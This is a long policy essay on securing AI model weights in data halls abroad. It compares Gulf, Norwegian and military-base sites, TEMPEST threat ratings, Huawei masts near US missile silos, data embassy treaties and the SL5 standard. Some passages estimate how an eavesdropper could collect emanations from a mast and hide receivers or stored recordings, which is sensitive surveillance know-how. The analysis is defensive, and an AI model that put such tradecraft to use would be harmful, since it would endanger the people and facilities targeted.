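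The US Air Force has flown its own F-35s from Al Dhafra, the base near the original campus site. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35* (2021) includes a photograph of one there in April 2019. The Air Force could withdraw its jets at any time and controlled who went near them, so the risk was smaller than in a sale. An AI lab with a data hall in Abu Dhabi is more like a buyer, because it can't move the building out of the country.

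Washington is now having the same argument with Saudi Arabia over a proposed $24 billion sale of 48 F-35s. The Pentagon's intelligence report said only US and Saudi personnel should enter the sites holding the jet's technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials warn China could acquire F-35 tech through Saudi Arabia*. Pentagon analysts questioned whether the kingdom would agree to limit contact with China's military and remove Chinese telecom equipment. Congress could still complicate the sale.

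### Huawei equipment near American missile silos

The US government has also investigated Huawei equipment on domestic cell towers near the bases that control nuclear missiles. The fullest account is CNN's *FBI investigation determined Chinese-made Huawei equipment could disrupt US nuclear arsenal communications* (Lillis, July 2022). It is based on interviews with more than a dozen anonymous sources, but the FBI has not published its findings.

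Viaero, a regional phone company, signed a contract with Huawei in late 2011, and a decade later it had Huawei equipment on all of its roughly 1,000 towers in five western states. One tower with Huawei equipment stood a third of a mile (about 540 meters) from a missile silo in Montana, according to House Oversight Committee Republicans (2022).

The FBI became suspicious of Huawei because it was selling cheap equipment to rural companies in deals that seemed unprofitable but placed its products near military sites. Investigators looked for sales that made no financial sense, then examined the equipment. They concluded that it could capture and disrupt restricted military communications, including some used by the command in charge of nuclear weapons.

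Lillis's sources couldn't say whether anyone had used the equipment this way, and it is unclear whether US intelligence ever determined that the towers had sent intercepted data to Beijing. Sources told her that such a transfer is very hard to prove. Huawei denied the allegation, saying that its equipment works only in commercial frequencies and can't access those reserved for the military, and that US regulators had tested and certified all of it.

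The best-supported intelligence collection in the case came through public video feeds, not Huawei's radios. Viaero had put high-definition cameras on its towers to show weather and traffic, and the cameras also recorded military convoys. Three sources said US intelligence had determined that people in China were watching the feeds. Some of the cameras ran on Huawei networks, but anyone with an internet connection could have watched the feeds.

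Outside experts doubted the most alarming claims. In The War Zone's *Nuclear Experts Question Possible Effects Of Chinese Cell Towers*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that cell phones operate at very different frequencies from the military communications in question. The nuclear historian Stephen Schwartz added that the missile force relies mainly on buried landlines. He thought the greater danger was that the towers could track phones and show who worked at the silos, on which shifts, and where they lived. A spy service could use this information to choose people to recruit.

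The government's response was slow. After the FBI briefed the White House in 2019, regulators moved to ban small phone companies from using subsidies to buy Huawei equipment, and Congress provided about $1.9 billion to replace it. Companies applied to remove about 24,000 pieces of Chinese equipment. Removing them all would have cost over $3 billion more than the fund held. By October 2022, none of the Huawei equipment had been removed, according to the House Oversight Committee (2022).

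The Commerce Department opened its own investigation and subpoenaed Huawei in April 2021, as Alper (2022) reported in *U.S. probes China's Huawei over equipment near missile silos*. The department demanded seven years of records on any foreign parties with access to American user data that Huawei had collected. The Chinese embassy replied that Washington was abusing the idea of national security "without providing any solid proof." No outcome of the investigation appears to be public.

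The replacement program is still unfinished. In June 2026 the regulator widened its ban to cover older Huawei and ZTE products (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*). In August, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported continuing weaknesses. By late September the regulator had recently given companies in the program more time (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). The United States has spent more than six years on a job that it asked the UAE to do in four, which makes the Emirati objection about time look reasonable.

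### Could a mast collect emanations from a data hall?

The argument that a Chinese-built mast threatens a data hall has four premises, and all of them have to be true:

1. The mast stands close enough to the hall.
2. Its maker, or whoever maintains it, can alter it.
3. Nobody would notice the alteration.
4. The signal is usable at that distance.

Distance is the easiest condition to meet. Thousands of people will work on the Abu Dhabi campus and expect mobile coverage there. If each mast covers a one-kilometer radius, the campus's 26 square kilometers would need about 10 masts, and every hall would be within a kilometer of one. The carriers might therefore build masts inside the fence, where the 2.5 kilometers of desert would offer no protection against them. The mast locations aren't public, so this is an inference from how mobile networks work.

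A maker can probably also alter its equipment after installation. Manufacturers send software updates to base stations, and US officials worried that China could exploit updates to the towers near the silos. An update can change what a radio records, but it can't add an antenna or make the radio receive frequencies that its hardware blocks. Those changes require a visit to the mast. In the American case, Viaero took over maintenance from Huawei soon after installation, which would have reduced Huawei's opportunities to make them. There is no public information on who services the masts around the Gulf campuses.

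Some alterations would be easier to notice than others. Eduardo Rojas, who runs a radio laboratory at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, said experts might have to take a device apart down to its chips to prove that it has hidden functions. But Viaero's chief executive, Frank DiRico, told Lillis that the company monitored its network well and had a good idea of whether anything inappropriate was going on.

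DiRico's kind of monitoring might catch the data leaving the mast. A receiver taking 10 million 16-bit readings a second would produce 160 megabits a second, or about 1.7 terabytes a day. A busy 5G mast handles more than that, but a constant upload that matched no customer's traffic should stand out to an operator looking for it. A spy could avoid the network by storing the recordings in the cabinet and collecting them during maintenance visits.

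Jim Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Alper that no intelligence agency would pass up the chance to put a receiver on a tower. A tower is good cover because it already has power, cooling, height and a reason to be covered in antennas. A guard who would question a parked van would ignore a tower.

The argument is weakest on whether the signal could be picked up. Equipment on the towers near the silos could at least have been picking up signals from transmitters. In the most relevant experiment on model weights, Horvath and colleagues measured a single gaming card from one meter away. In free space, the signal at 500 meters would be 250,000 times weaker. If the background noise stayed the same, an eavesdropper would need 250,000 times as many recordings, or 500 billion. Collecting them at 50 a second would take more than 300 years and yield only partial information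 about one weight.

The antennas in e&'s planned network have 256 transmitting and receiving channels. Combining them could in principle make reception 256 times more sensitive than with a single antenna, which would cut the time to about 15 months. An eight-inch concrete wall would raise it again to about 20 years, based on the 12 decibels listed in the Air Force manual. These figures ignore the other 100,000 GPUs in the hall and the mast's own transmitters, which would be far stronger than any chip's signal. They also assume that the chip's signal falls within the frequencies the antennas are built to receive.

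The second, third and fourth premises also conflict with each other. An alteration hidden in Huawei's software or chips would be very hard to find, but it would have to use antennas designed for phones. A specialized receiver would collect emanations better, but it would be a separate box that anyone who opened the cabinet could see. There is no public evidence that anyone has collected emanations from a mast by either method.

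A mast would be far more useful for watching the people who work in the hall. Phones identify themselves to the network all day, so the carrier could learn when the lab's engineers arrive, where they live and whom they meet. Schwartz's point about missile crews applies equally to the few administrators who hold a lab's encryption keys. Leaving personal phones outside the campus would do little to prevent this tracking, because the engineers would still carry them at home.

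Buying masts from Nokia instead of Huawei would protect against China but not against the host. Engineers from a state-controlled carrier could attach a receiver to a mast of any make without the manufacturer's help.

### Masts compared with embassies and offices

The legible US rules focus on places foreigners occupy, such as embassies and the premises in the 200-meter condition, and barely cover who built the equipment nearby. The bans on construction materials from certain countries are an exception, but they apply only to the SCIF itself. Drafters in 1993 had little reason to think about phone masts, which were much rarer then.

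A CTTA could still include a mast in a review. A locked enclosure around an e& mast within 100 meters of a SCIF would count as a foreign-controlled area on ODNI's checklist, even if Nokia built the mast.

| | Embassy | Chinese company's office | Chinese-built mast run by a Gulf carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely distance from the campus | Far, in the capital | Wherever the company can rent | Possibly inside the fence |
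| Who is there | Staff at all hours | Staff on workdays | Nobody between service visits |
| Who may search it | Nobody without the embassy's consent | Host police | The carrier and host police |
| Room for special equipment | Plenty | Plenty | A cabinet |

An occupied building poses a greater emanation threat than a mast at the same distance, because its staff can install large receivers, adjust them as conditions change and analyze recordings on the spot. Diplomatic law also protects an embassy from searches, so the host couldn't remove a receiver there. But a mast can be much closer. In free space, a receiver 500 meters from a hall gets 400 times as much signal power as one 10 kilometers away.

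A building can be a threat even if a foreign government neither owns nor occupies it. In 2017 China offered to spend $100 million on a garden at the National Arboretum in Washington, with a 70-foot pagoda on one of the city's highest points, two miles from the Capitol. Chinese officials wanted to ship the materials in diplomatic pouches, which US customs officers are not allowed to open. Because the land was federal, US officials were able to stop the project, and they quietly did so before construction started, according to Lillis.

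A tenant at a Gulf campus would have to ask its host for similar protection. It could ask to approve the location of new masts, have its own engineers present when anyone opens a cabinet, and choose the supplier for any mast inside the fence. The carrier could agree to all of this without replacing the rest of its network, so the UAE's objections about time and price in the F-35 talks would hardly apply.

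## Whether any site abroad can be rated low-threat

A tenant could win all of these concessions and still be in a high threat environment, because the US government rates the location and a lease can't change the rating. "Low-threat" can therefore mean two things. A site is formally low-threat if the government has put its location in the lowest of the three TEMPEST classes. It is low-threat in practice if an eavesdropper has little chance of getting anything valuable out of that particular hall.

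The risk at a particular site can differ from its country's threat rating. A well-guarded vault can be safe in a hostile capital, and a hall next to a public street can be easy to eavesdrop on even in a country with the best possible rating.

### Low ratings outside the United States

The rules allow a foreign location to be rated low-threat. NSTISSC's 1993 instruction set requirements for high, medium and low threat environments outside the United States, and covered American territory in a separate paragraph. The NSA withheld the country names, so the low class could have been nearly empty, but NSTISSC is unlikely to have written detailed conditions for a class with no countries in it.

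The 200-meter condition for Secret facilities would be pointless if the countries on the threat list had no premises in low-threat environments. A Chinese embassy or company in Abu Dhabi therefore wouldn't rule out a low rating by itself.

Another legible fragment is less favorable to a Gulf campus. It shows that the ratings in Annex A depended partly on whether intelligence services target some kind of "presence." The missing word before "presence" probably refers to the United States. An AI campus full of American models is a large new American presence. If it attracts more spies to Abu Dhabi, a rating that was right before construction could be wrong by the time the campus opens.

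A lab has no obvious way to get its site rated, because the government rates places to protect its own information. Even if a lab had a rating, it couldn't advertise it, because the ratings are classified.

### The case against a Gulf host

No outsider can show that the UAE or Saudi Arabia lacks a low threat rating. The argument that neither country should have one rests on several claims about the Gulf, and there is a reasonable reply to each.

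Hostile intelligence services work in the Gulf. China and Russia have diplomats and businesspeople there, and the CIA reportedly ran an operation against G42 in Abu Dhabi. Foreign services also work in London, Oslo and Washington, so their presence matters less than whether the host makes their work dangerous. The UAE's record on this is mixed, if it really failed to notice what China was building at Khalifa Port.

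State-controlled companies run Abu Dhabi's power supply and phone networks. The same is true in many countries, including some of the closest US allies, so if this alone ruled out a low rating, almost no country could get one. Abu Dhabi is more unusual in that the same man oversees national security and chairs the company behind the campus.

The tenant can't search the surroundings. Under the definition of inspectable space, distance can substitute for the ability to search, and a site of 26 square kilometers has plenty of it. Distance works against a Chinese or Russian service outside the fence, but not against an Emirati officer in a patrol truck inside it.

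The weights are extremely valuable, but a defender of a low rating could answer that their value should be considered in the review of a particular facility, where sensitivity is one of the six factors. A CTTA could accept that Abu Dhabi was a low-threat environment and still recommend shielding for a hall that held something unusually valuable.

The host might steal the model weights or let someone else do it. The best argument against this concern is that the UAE depends on American military protection and would be foolish to risk it, but this deterrent is weak against passive collection.

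Most of these claims would also count against Norway and, with small changes, against Virginia. The case against a Gulf host therefore depends mainly on how much Washington trusts that host. A medium rating for the UAE seems more plausible than a low one, because its government has hired hackers to spy on American targets and has close ties to China. The NSA blacked out most of the rating criteria, so this is a guess, and someone who had read them in full might find it badly wrong.

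### Four places to put a hall

The most promising Saudi site for an American lab is probably one that Amazon runs, because fewer Saudi insiders would be near the machines. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that Amazon and Humain plan to offer up to 50 megawatts in the kingdom's first "AI Zone" by 2028. At two kilowatts per GPU, that would power about 25,000 GPUs.

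Norway, a close ally, has a data center under construction at Narvik, in the far north. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that the builder Hent has signed contracts for three buildings totaling 100 megawatts. The cloud company Nscale is developing the site, and OpenAI is a customer. Hent has started work and plans to finish in 2027.

The fourth candidate is a hall inside an American military base abroad. No such project appears to be public, so its entries in the table are general.

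| | Abu Dhabi campus | Saudi AI Zone | Narvik | US base abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | First 200 MW expected in December 2026 | Up to 50 MW by 2028 | 100 MW under construction, due in 2027 | No public plan |
| Hostile collectors | China, Russia, Iran, possibly the host | Same | Mainly Russia and China | Depends on the country, but bases attract spies |
| Land | G42 company develops the site | Probably state-linked | Commercial developer | US forces inside the fence, host outside |
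| Utilities | State-controlled | State-controlled | State-owned grid; energy company helps manage the site | Usually the host's grid, with backup generators |
| Telecommunications | State-linked carriers, Huawei equipment in the country | Same | Largest carrier is state-controlled | Military network inside, host's cables outside |
| Who may search outside the fence | Emirati police | Saudi police | Norwegian police | Host police |

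The Norwegian column is similar to the Emirati one. The Norwegian state owns the national grid operator, Statnett, and just over half of Telenor, the largest phone company. Nscale has also formed a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the data center facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. A local energy company could therefore have a larger role inside the Narvik site than TAQA needs to have in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI also has to rely on the Norwegian police to deal with a suspicious van parked outside the site.

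Norway is also close to a hostile intelligence service. Narvik is about 450 kilometers from Russia, and a 2021 agreement lets American forces use an air station and a naval station in the same area. Russia has good reasons to watch this part of Norway even without an AI data center there.

Norway is safer because its officials would probably not use their access to steal a model. Norway relies on the United States for its defense, as the UAE does, but it has no state-backed AI company that would save years of work by obtaining a stolen American model. Its courts and newspapers are also independent enough to expose a government that tried. Norway may appear on the NSA's 1995 list of capable attackers, though Cryptome marked that reading as uncertain. Even if the reading is right, the capability matters much less without a motive.

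Telenor also chose Ericsson over Huawei for its 5G network in 2019. This makes a Chinese-built mast next to the site less likely, but a Russian intelligence service could still rent a house nearby.

A military base is much better than the other three at keeping the host out, because American troops control the gate and the ground around the hall. A 200-megawatt hall could fit on about half a square kilometer, based on the planned campus in Shackelford County, Texas. The hall would probably use more power than the rest of the base, so the military would have to draw on the host's grid or build a large power plant of its own.

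A base would still have the threat rating of its surroundings, so a hall on an American compound in the UAE would be rated the same as Stargate UAE, even if it was much safer in practice. Of the four candidates, Narvik seems the most likely to have a low rating. A base seems the best choice if the lab mainly fears the host country, though neither advantage would help much if a missile hit the building.

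### Base agreements and embassies

Washington could also try to improve a site's legal status. NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces, a good model of what a base agreement can do, lets a visiting force police the premises it occupies. Outside those premises, its military police can act only by arrangement with the host, and only as far as necessary to keep order among their own troops. They couldn't search a local company's van there on suspicion that it contained a receiver.

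Agreements with Gulf hosts may have different terms, and the one with the UAE doesn't appear to be public. A commercial hall might not qualify in any case, because hosts usually grant land for military purposes. A base has the advantage of being under US government control, so the government could classify the weights and still keep them there.

An embassy has stronger protection from the host. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, host officials may not enter without the head of mission's consent, and the host has a special duty to protect the premises. But a mission may not use its premises in ways incompatible with its functions, which don't normally include selling access to an AI model. The mission also needs the host's consent to open offices outside the city where it is based. A 200-megawatt data center in the desert would therefore be hard to justify as an embassy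 annex.

Embassy guards have no police powers in the street. The convention that makes an embassy inviolable also protects rival embassies, so asking the host to search a Chinese mission for receivers would mean asking it to break that convention.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is an arrangement that gives a government's computers in another country some of an embassy's protection. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg, under a treaty the two countries signed in June 2017. Monaco followed in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

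The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), a Luxembourg parliamentary bill, contains the full treaty and the Luxembourg government's explanation. No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, its data has the status of state archives, and Estonia may use any encryption it likes. Luxembourg must protect the premises against intrusion or damage to the same standard as it protects itself.

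The government explained that the site isn't legally an embassy, despite the nickname, and that the Vienna Convention doesn't apply to it. The treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg gives no immunity to the people who work there. It protects a dedicated space that Luxembourg provides, but doesn't restrict what Luxembourg's officials do outside the walls of that space.

The treaty also presumes Estonia's approval in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures. This is sensible, but host officials could enter the room during a real or staged emergency.

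Under the treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg, Luxembourg's duty to protect the premises from intrusion and damage may not cover a passive receiver next door, which causes neither. Another article bans interference with the confidentiality of Estonia's communications, and a lawyer could argue that this covers compromising emanations. But Estonia would first have to find the receiver, and the treaty gives it no right to search outside the premises.

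Bahrain's law protects foreign customers' data but not the building that houses it. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018) places the content that a foreign customer stores in a Bahraini data center under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home country. The decree defines content to include software, data and computational results, so it should cover model weights and outputs. It applies only to countries and data centers that Bahrain's cabinet has designated.

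The decree does not make data centers inviolable, and it requires the cloud provider to send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of any order the provider receives from a foreign court or authority about the content. If an American court ordered a lab's provider to preserve certain records, the Bahraini government would soon know.

Saudi Arabia has proposed something more ambitious in its draft Global AI Hub Law. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three kinds of hub:

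- A private hub is for a foreign government's own data and services. A bilateral agreement would set out the immunities of its staff, premises, communications and equipment.
- An extended hub has a foreign operator, whose home government has to guarantee that it obeys the relevant laws. It also requires a bilateral agreement.
- A virtual hub has a service provider that hosts customers' content under the law of their home country.

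An American lab would fit best in an extended or virtual hub, because private hubs are reserved for governments. In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably thought the hosted content might harm the kingdom or another state. They might argue that a model that can write malicious software meets that condition.

The private hub comes closest to an embassy. Saudi officials could enter only for critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*. The kingdom would also pledge to safeguard the hub's connectivity and resources, which would help keep it running but wouldn't limit what the power company records about its electrical load.

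The draft doesn't seem to have become law. The public consultation closed in May 2025, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated law firm guide, describes the draft as not yet enacted. It is also missing from a list of new Saudi technology policies in DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (July 2026), but this is weak evidence because the list covers only recent documents.

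One reason for the delay may be that Saudi Arabia could get AI chips without the law. Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders had seen embassy status as a way for the kingdom to get chips that the United States restricted. Nvidia then announced a deal for 18,000 chips before the law had passed.

### Legal protection stops at the fence

The arrangements differ in who can use them and how quickly the host can end them.

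| Arrangement | Who can use it | Main protection inside | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agreement | Visiting military forces | The force polices its own premises | Varies; Uzbekistan gave US forces 180 days to leave in 2005 |
| Embassy | Diplomatic missions | No entry without consent | Host can break off relations, but must still protect the premises |
| Estonia's data embassy | Estonia | No entry without approval, except in emergencies | 24 months' notice |
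| Bahrain's 2018 law | Customers from designated countries | Home-country law governs the content | Protection lasts 120 days after a country's removal |
| Saudi draft, private hub | Foreign governments | Immunities agreed between the two governments | Protection lasts at least 120 days after termination |
| Saudi draft, virtual hub | Providers and their foreign customers | Home-country law governs the content | Same |

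A short notice period matters less for model weights than for hardware. A lab could copy two terabytes of weights home in half an hour and delete the originals, but it couldn't remove 100,000 GPUs and their cooling equipment in 120 days without a lot of help from the host.

None of these arrangements gives a tenant the right to search a van on a public road, open a cabinet on a phone mast or inspect a substation. They were designed to stop officials from entering with a warrant, but an eavesdropper can collect emanations from outside the site. Legal status therefore gives a CTTA little reason to treat the surroundings as safer, though it may make the host more reluctant to send someone inside.

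A bilateral agreement could set better terms by giving Americans the right to join searches outside the fence at short notice and requiring the host to tell them about new buildings nearby. Some commentators have proposed data embassies under US jurisdiction for the Gulf campuses, but in 2025 Just Security wrote that nobody knew whether American officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would accept it. Jurisdiction over the data would settle whose courts can demand it, but the tenant would still have to negotiate separately for rights over the ground outside.

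### A rating made for government secrets

Even if the UAE or Norway has a low rating, a lab would still have to ask whether the rating was meant for something like model weights. NSTISSC's 1995 list of attackers was about threats to the US government. If the location ratings are too, they may understate the danger to a private company.

A friendly country may have little interest in American diplomatic cables but a strong interest in a model that could transform its economy. It might also expect a milder reaction if caught, since stealing from a company is less of an insult than bugging an embassy. French intelligence has long had a reputation for spying on foreign businesses, even those of allies.

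A site's threat level depends heavily on the value of the information it holds. A hypothetical operation that costs $20 million and has a 5% chance of success makes sense only if the information is worth more than $400 million. Few embassy documents are worth that much to anyone, but the weights of a leading model easily could be. The same street could therefore be low-threat for a consulate and high-threat for a data hall.

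This is why SL5 assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend. It is mainly meant to protect models that could automate AI research, and those models may exist soon. Thiergart and colleagues point out that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

Under SL5, every facility on the protected network must meet all the requirements, whether it is in Nevada or Riyadh. This could waste money at a site surrounded by miles of empty land. But a lab can't see the ratings, and it can't move a finished hall if the rating gets worse, so a uniform standard seems sensible for the few buildings that hold the most valuable models.

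The SL5 network would also have no connection to any outside network, because Thiergart and colleagues designed it for developing, training and internally using models. It therefore couldn't include a hall used to serve models to customers over the internet. A lab that followed the standard could use machines in Abu Dhabi for secret research behind an air gap or for selling access to a model, but it couldn't use the same machines for both.

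Training one model across several countries, for example partly in Texas and partly in a rented Gulf data center, would also be difficult. Under the draft, each group of machines with direct access to the weights stays in a single facility, data can leave only at a limited rate, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train a model at several distant sites.

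### Should emanations decide where to build?

Many security specialists would consider emanation ratings a distraction, because bribery and hacking are easier ways to get the entire model. On this view, a lab should choose its sites by power, price and network security, and TEMPEST protection is a concern for embassies rather than AI data centers.

Recent official guidance mostly fits this view. In August 2026, NIST published a draft on securing AI data centers. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an American law firm's summary, lists threats such as malicious insiders, tampered hardware, other tenants on the same machines and attacks on the links between data centers. Emanations aren't on the list, but NIST left the perimeter, the building, power and cooling to a related project, so the omission doesn't mean NIST considers emanations safe.

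The specialists are right about most data centers today. Suppose a Gulf data center has a 10% chance in a given year of losing its model weights to hackers, a 5% chance of losing them to an insider and a 0.5% chance of losing them through emanations. If the risks are independent, the total is about 14.9%. Moving to a country where the emanation risk is only 0.1% would lower the total to about 14.6%, which is too small a reduction to justify the move.

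If the lab gets much better at stopping hackers and insiders, so that each of those risks falls to 0.5%, the total risk in the Gulf is about 1.5%. Moving would then cut it to 1.1%, a reduction of about a quarter. These numbers are invented too, but they show why emanations matter more to a lab close to SL5 than to one that still has weak passwords.

The objection also treats the threats as more separate than they are. An insider and an eavesdropper both benefit if the host controls the guards, the repair crews and the rooms next door. A lab that moves from Abu Dhabi to Narvik mainly because it fears bribery would probably reduce the emanation threat as well. A move prompted by emanation concerns would likewise probably reduce the insider threat, so a TEMPEST review can be useful even if nobody ever tries to eavesdrop on the building.

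Emanations alone are therefore a poor reason to reject a country for ordinary commercial work, but they can justify choosing one part of a site over another, demanding control of the transformers, or keeping the few machines that hold encryption keys elsewhere.

### Which models go to the Gulf

With the AI Diffusion Rule gone, the US government has no clear public rule about which models companies may train or run in the Gulf. The July 2026 rule for the UAE leaves that choice to the companies.

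Just Security cites an unnamed administration official who said in 2025 that the G42 deal could put the world's most powerful AI training facility of 2029 in the UAE instead of the United States. This was before the war and the plan to disperse the campus, so perhaps no one still expects the campus to train leading models.

Companies have said little about specific models. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether its most capable weights will be at Stargate UAE. According to Just Security, Anthropic took a clearer position on chips, supporting the Diffusion Rule and calling for chips to stay in democratic countries. That article predates the July rule, and Anthropic's view of the Gulf may have changed since.

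The size of a campus gives a rough idea of what it could do. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. They warned that the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. They estimated that each of Nvidia's GB200 chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s. If that holds for the GPUs in Abu Dhabi, the chips in the first 200 megawatts would equal about 250,000 H100s, and those in the full gigawatt about 1.25 million. Leading labs now train on larger clusters than they did in 2025, but a gigawatt is still plenty for serious research.

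Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep frontier AI development in the United States, partly because it might otherwise be unclear which country had ultimate authority over the systems. Security against eavesdropping is another reason to do so. A US lab operating at home can call on police and counterintelligence officers whose government wants the weights to stay secret. That government also has little motive to steal them, whereas the host government's motive is the hardest part of the Gulf case to resolve.

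Foreign spies can get close to targets in the United States too, as China's proposed pagoda in Washington and the Huawei towers near the Montana missile silos show. A data hall in a California office park could easily be more exposed to a Chinese receiver than one in the middle of a guarded site in the Emirati desert. Keeping model weights in the United States makes sense only if the lab also protects the building.

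The policy also has drawbacks. Data centers need land and electricity, and local opposition can delay them in the United States. A complete ban on running American models in the Gulf would waste chips that companies have already bought and leave customers there to Chinese competitors. It would also cover models whose theft might do little harm, such as those about to become obsolete.

A reasonable compromise is to sort models by what a thief could do with them. A lab could run older or less capable models in Abu Dhabi and keep at home any model that substantially speeds up AI research. It could send a newer model abroad once a better one has replaced it in its own work. The host would then have less reason to steal, because the models on site would be several months behind the lab's best, and the lab could still sell a useful product.

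The difficulty is deciding which models are too dangerous to send. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft leaves this threshold to the company. A company that has filled a gigawatt campus with its own customers has a strong financial reason to set the threshold just above its newest model. The US government could set it instead, and could make compliance a condition of the approval that G42 needs to renew by April 2027. It would then need enough access to the foreign data hall to check which weights were there, and the July rule did not provide that access.
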